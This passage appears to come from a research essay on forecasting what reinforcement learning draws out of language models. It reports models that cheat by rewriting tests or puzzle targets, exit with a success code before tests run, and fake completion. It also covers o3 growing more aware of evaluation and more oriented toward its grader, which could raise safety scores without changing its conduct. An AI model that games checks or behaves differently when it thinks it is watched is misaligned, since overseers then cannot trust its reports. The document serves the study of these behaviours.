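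Six of the eight models got better at the puzzles and didn't learn to cheat. They probably knew the arithmetic already, so training gave them neither a new skill nor a new disposition. After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated on about 60% of the puzzles, always by changing the target. It could already change a number in a file, so training gave it a new disposition but no new skill.

A model can also gain a skill while keeping other behavior from pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar model learned to merge steps but still wrote mostly valid steps, as in its pretraining text, even though the reward didn't require valid steps.

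Skill and disposition can also change together. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied tasks that required behavior they couldn't elicit from the base model. On these tasks, RLVR moved the model's written reasoning further from ordinary language than supervised fine-tuning did. An odd writing style is a mild change in disposition, but it would be more worrying if a model learned to find security flaws it couldn't find before and habitually exploited them.

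Evidence that training created a skill therefore doesn't show whether it also changed the model's dispositions. A model that goes from no successes to a perfect score on DELTA's factory puzzles may be just as honest as before.

### What stays predictable

People can predict some of what training creates from facts they can know beforehand, such as which skills the model already has. In the Boolean circuit experiment, they could have predicted from the token limit that if Qwen3-4B learned to solve the harder circuits, it would do so by merging steps it already knew. Predicting which steps it would merge would have been harder.

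The reward also rules out a lot. A model that earns full reward must be doing something the checker accepts, however strange its method.

The training tasks also set limits, because training can only reinforce exploits that the environment allows. In Countdown-Code, cheating means changing the puzzle or the test. Golechha and colleagues built three flaws into their programming environment, one of which let a program exit with a success code before any test could run. A developer who knows every flaw can list the ways of cheating that training might reinforce, but nobody is likely to know every flaw in a large, realistic environment.

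### Which strategy training finds

When several strategies earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one a model will adopt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat in Countdown-Code from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before applying reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions involved cheating. The model then cheated on up to 96% of puzzles, nearly always by rewriting the test, while the 3B model had always changed the target.

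The two models differ in size as well as training, but the fine-tuning examples probably explain the choice of exploit. When o4-mini cheated, it tended to tamper with the test. Someone who had read the fine-tuning data could have guessed which exploit the 7B model would adopt, so knowing about the starting model helps with prediction here even though knowing the reward alone doesn't. The data would not have been enough to predict every outcome, because Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and hardly ever cheated.

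### When the change comes

The timing of abrupt changes, like the jump in DELTA after about 450 flat steps, is hard to predict. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is a small test of how much can be predicted from the starting rate. The company had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word, with a separate 100-step run for each word.

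The last column below shows what would happen if every step multiplied the word's odds by the same factor, as in the simple selection model used earlier for test exploitation. The factor, about 1.25, comes from the result for "forgotten".

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% | Steps at a constant growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
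| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 29 |

The simple model works for the two most common words but badly underestimates the time for the others. At first, with 128 stories per step and a starting rate of 0.16%, about four in five steps would contain no "Tuesday" to reinforce. Prime Intellect concludes that a rare exploit emerges slowly but is not safe, and "Tuesday" had reached a rate of 47.7% when its run ended.

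The starting rates are also uncertain. All of them match whole numbers of occurrences in 640 stories, with "Tuesday" appearing once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. If Prime Intellect measured the rates from a sample of that size, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and we can't tell from the data which of the three words was rarest.

In more realistic tasks, a higher starting rate can even go with slower learning. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on programming problems with flawed tests and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited the flaw. Some models that exploited the flaw more often before training took longer to reach that step. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem, and it varied by chance. When Deng and colleagues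 used five runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings, their predictions were off by 23.5% on average.

### How a habit spreads

Golechha and colleagues taught models about exploits by training them on invented documents. Before reinforcement learning, this knowledge mostly didn't make the models exploit tests more often. During reinforcement learning, the OLMo models learned to exploit tests, but OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did not.

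Two training runs of the 7B OLMo model differed only in their random seed, and the model learned to exploit the tests in both. But in an evaluation of whether it would frame a colleague, the model from one run acted badly 65% of the time and the model from the other 39%. A training setting could also change how openly a model cheated. In experiments that described the exploits in the prompt, adding a KL penalty led a larger OLMo model to exploit tests while writing in its reasoning that it was solving the problem.

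A model family's behavior in one experiment may not hold in another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that after supervised fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models generalized exploitation to new programming problems much more readily than Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models also learned exploitation very slowly under reinforcement learning. But GPT-OSS was the family that resisted in Golechha and colleagues' experiment with documents, and Qwen3 models learned to exploit tests in *SimHack*.

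None of these behaviors needed a skill that the models clearly lacked. A small language model can write "Tuesday", and one that has read about an exploit can copy it. So the hardest things to predict about a disposition are hard to predict even when training only elicits it. If training can also create behaviors, the main added difficulty is that the list of possible behaviors is incomplete.

### Evaluation awareness in o3

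Few studies have followed a disposition through reinforcement learning in a leading commercial model. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked evaluation awareness, defined here as the model's written reasoning identifying the situation as a test of its alignment. They examined a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They tested the model in situations from an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, where it could, for example, falsify a log or claim to have finished an impossible task.

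Between the early and late checkpoints, the share of responses showing evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on alignment tests. Over the same period, it did not become significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when researchers asked it directly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training changed the model's tendency to mention tests rather than its ability to recognize them.

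The behavior was already present at the start, since a rate of 2% would produce about three examples in 150 responses. Relative to the early checkpoint, this is elicitation. But that checkpoint may already have gone through other training, so the result doesn't show whether the behavior came from pretraining.

It also isn't obvious how the reward increased evaluation awareness. On OpenAI's tests of hard engineering tasks, which were probably more like the training tasks, evaluation awareness stayed at zero throughout. A broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both the engineering and the alignment tests. Metagaming is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. Thinking about how a task will be graded could easily help a model earn reward on engineering problems, and in an alignment test the same habit might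 lead it to remark that someone is testing its alignment.

Someone might have predicted from the reward that the model would think more about graders, but it would have been much harder to predict what the model would do as a result. In a test that invited it to give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers, misaligned actions were about as common at the end of training as at the start. Further training before release cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test, but raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform.

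These numbers come from one company's unpublished training run, though OpenAI has seen metagaming increase in later runs too. They measure only what the model wrote, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the drop in the log test means the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

### The same habit in an open model

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used OLMo-3's public checkpoints to trace evaluation awareness back to pretraining. They sampled 8 responses to each of 444 harmful or adversarial prompts. At the last pretraining checkpoint they tested, about 68% of responses contained a properly marked chain of thought, and about 1.2% of those, or roughly 29 responses, mentioned that the prompt might be a test. That is enough to show that the behavior existed before any fine-tuning.

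Supervised fine-tuning made the model mention a test much more often, preference tuning sharply reduced these mentions, and RLVR then raised them by about half on average. The fine-tuning data explain the first increase, because the model was imitating DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned a test in 21% of its responses to a set of safety prompts.

From the preference data, a forecaster would have expected tuning to make mentions of a test more common, since they appeared in 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones for the same safety prompts. Instead, they became rarer. Bharadwaj and Kirk think this happened because most of the preferred responses didn't contain them, but this is another explanation after the fact. They couldn't examine the reinforcement learning stage in the same way because OLMo's developers didn't release its rollouts.

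### Seeking the grader's approval

Counting remarks about graders doesn't show whether a model acts on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy read documents that reversed these preferences. The measure, called the grader gap, is

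grader gap = (share of list comprehensions when the grader favors them) − (share when the grader favors loops)

If the first copy used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points. A model that followed the user instead would have a negative gap.

Across checkpoints of a capabilities-focused o3 run, the gap tended to grow. It stayed small when the documents set the user against OpenAI's leadership, where we would expect it to grow too if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. In two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on.

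This method measures what the behavior depends on, which no number of ordinary samples can reveal. It doesn't show that reward-seeking was absent at first, since an unmodified GPT-OSS model already had a gap of 33 points on list comprehensions. A version that another group had trained to exploit rewards had a gap of 86.

The reward can also determine the direction of change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two reinforcement learning runs of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Deception about tool use increased in the run that produced reward hacking and decreased in the ordinary run. A theory of the pretrained model that left out the reward could not have predicted both results.

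### Changes in the language of reasoning

During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in its reasoning to refer to whatever might be grading it. Early in the run, these words were rare and less often had that meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found them only after a lot of reading by hand. A study that counted only words from a list fixed at the beginning would have missed part of the change.

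Sullivan and Koller found that separate RLVR runs developed different unusual language even when they started from the same model and used the same data. One could have predicted that the wording would drift, but not which wording each run would produce. Their link between drift and new abilities depends on the starting model having been unable to solve the tasks. A limited number of failed attempts can suggest this but not prove it.

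Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, but the theorem doesn't imply that highly capable models must end up with unreadable reasoning. It measures drift as the KL divergence between human text and the model's output, including the final answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose human text gives the wrong answer to a question 10% of the time. As the model's own error rate approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, even if the model reasons in plain English. It grows slowly, reaching only about 1.1 nats at an error rate of one in a million. They acknowledge that all the drift can be in the answers but still count it as language drift.

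### A direct test

To test whether a theory of the base model can predict dispositions, researchers would choose a disposition and measure how often the base model shows it, using many prompts and many samples of each. Before training, they would publish predictions of which behavior each of several rewards will favor, roughly when that behavior will become dominant, and how often it will appear in situations unlike the training tasks. They would train with each reward several times, since results vary with the random seed, and test the trained models in situations not used in training or in making the predictions.

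The prediction would also need a baseline for comparison, such as the guess that whichever behavior earns the most reward will dominate after training. If knowledge of the base model didn't improve on that guess, it would help little with forecasting, even if every behavior had been accessible before training.

Deng and colleagues carried out a large part of this plan. Before training, they drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 programming problems and sorted them into correct solutions, exploits and everything else. Their simulator, SimHack, starts from the rates of these three categories on each problem. At each simulated step, it draws responses at random and adjusts the rates, including those for other problems, according to rules learned from real training runs.

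Researchers fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then used it to predict when exploitation would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight different training setups. The average error was 11.3%, or 12.9% without one setup whose error was exactly zero, probably because exploitation never took over in either the real or the simulated runs. They also used SimHack to choose four orderings of the problems before trying them. On average, exploitation took over 96.6% later with these orderings than with four others.

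These are real forecasts, but they rely on earlier training runs in the same kind of flawed environment and on a list of behaviors fixed in advance. They show that someone who has watched a small model learn an exploit can predict when a larger one will. A theory of pretraining would have to predict this without the earlier runs. The starting models had also already gone through post-training, since they have a thinking mode, which Deng and colleagues turned off. The forecasts cover only the training problems, so they can't show whether exploitation would spread to other situations.

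Measuring the rarest behaviors requires a better method than drawing more samples. EleutherAI, a research group, tried importance sampling, in which a helper model writes the opening words of the reasoning and the studied model continues from there. Each exploit is then weighted by the studied model's probability of writing that opening, divided by the helper's. If the helper writes an opening 10% of the time and the studied model would write it once in a million responses, an exploit that follows counts as 0.00001 of an exploit.

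At the first checkpoint, the estimate based on openings about exploiting the test put the exploit rate at about 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling found about 3 in 10,000. Most of the model's early exploits didn't begin with such openings. The trend in the estimates still predicted which exploits would become common. However, the comparison mainly separated a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, and it used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

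### Why dispositions lack a clean check

Pass@k works because a program can check each answer and one sound solution shows that a model can solve the problem. Dishonesty is harder to measure this way, because a single dishonest act doesn't establish a dishonest disposition, and it can be unclear whether an act was dishonest at all. At one early checkpoint, EleutherAI found 56 successful exploits. In 62.5% of them, the reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and these exploits looked like accidents. By a later checkpoint, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words. A count of exploits doesn't distinguish accidental ones from deliberate ones, though only deliberate cheating helps much in predicting how the model will act elsewhere.

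Any automatic rule for identifying exploits also needs a cutoff. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, a program counted as an exploit only if it passed every example shown in the prompt and failed every hidden test. This avoids counting an honest but incomplete solution as an exploit. But a program that memorizes the examples and returns 0 for everything else won't count as an exploit if the answer to even one hidden test is 0.

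A language model can judge behavior that no fixed rule can define, but when the behavior is rare, even a small rate of false positives can greatly inflate its measured frequency. Suppose a base model is deceptive in one of every 10,000 responses, so that a sample of a million contains about 100 deceptive ones. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest responses will add about 1,000 false cases, making the starting rate look 11 times as high as it is.

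The model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. In the study that Bharadwaj and Kirk built on, refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among responses that mentioned a test than among other responses. Some of that difference may arise because the prompts most likely to make a model suspect a test are also the ones it would refuse anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether awareness itself changes behavior, with a clear effect in one model and little in others. If awareness does change a model's behavior, training that makes the model more alert to tests could improve its safety scores without changing how it acts when it doesn't suspect one.
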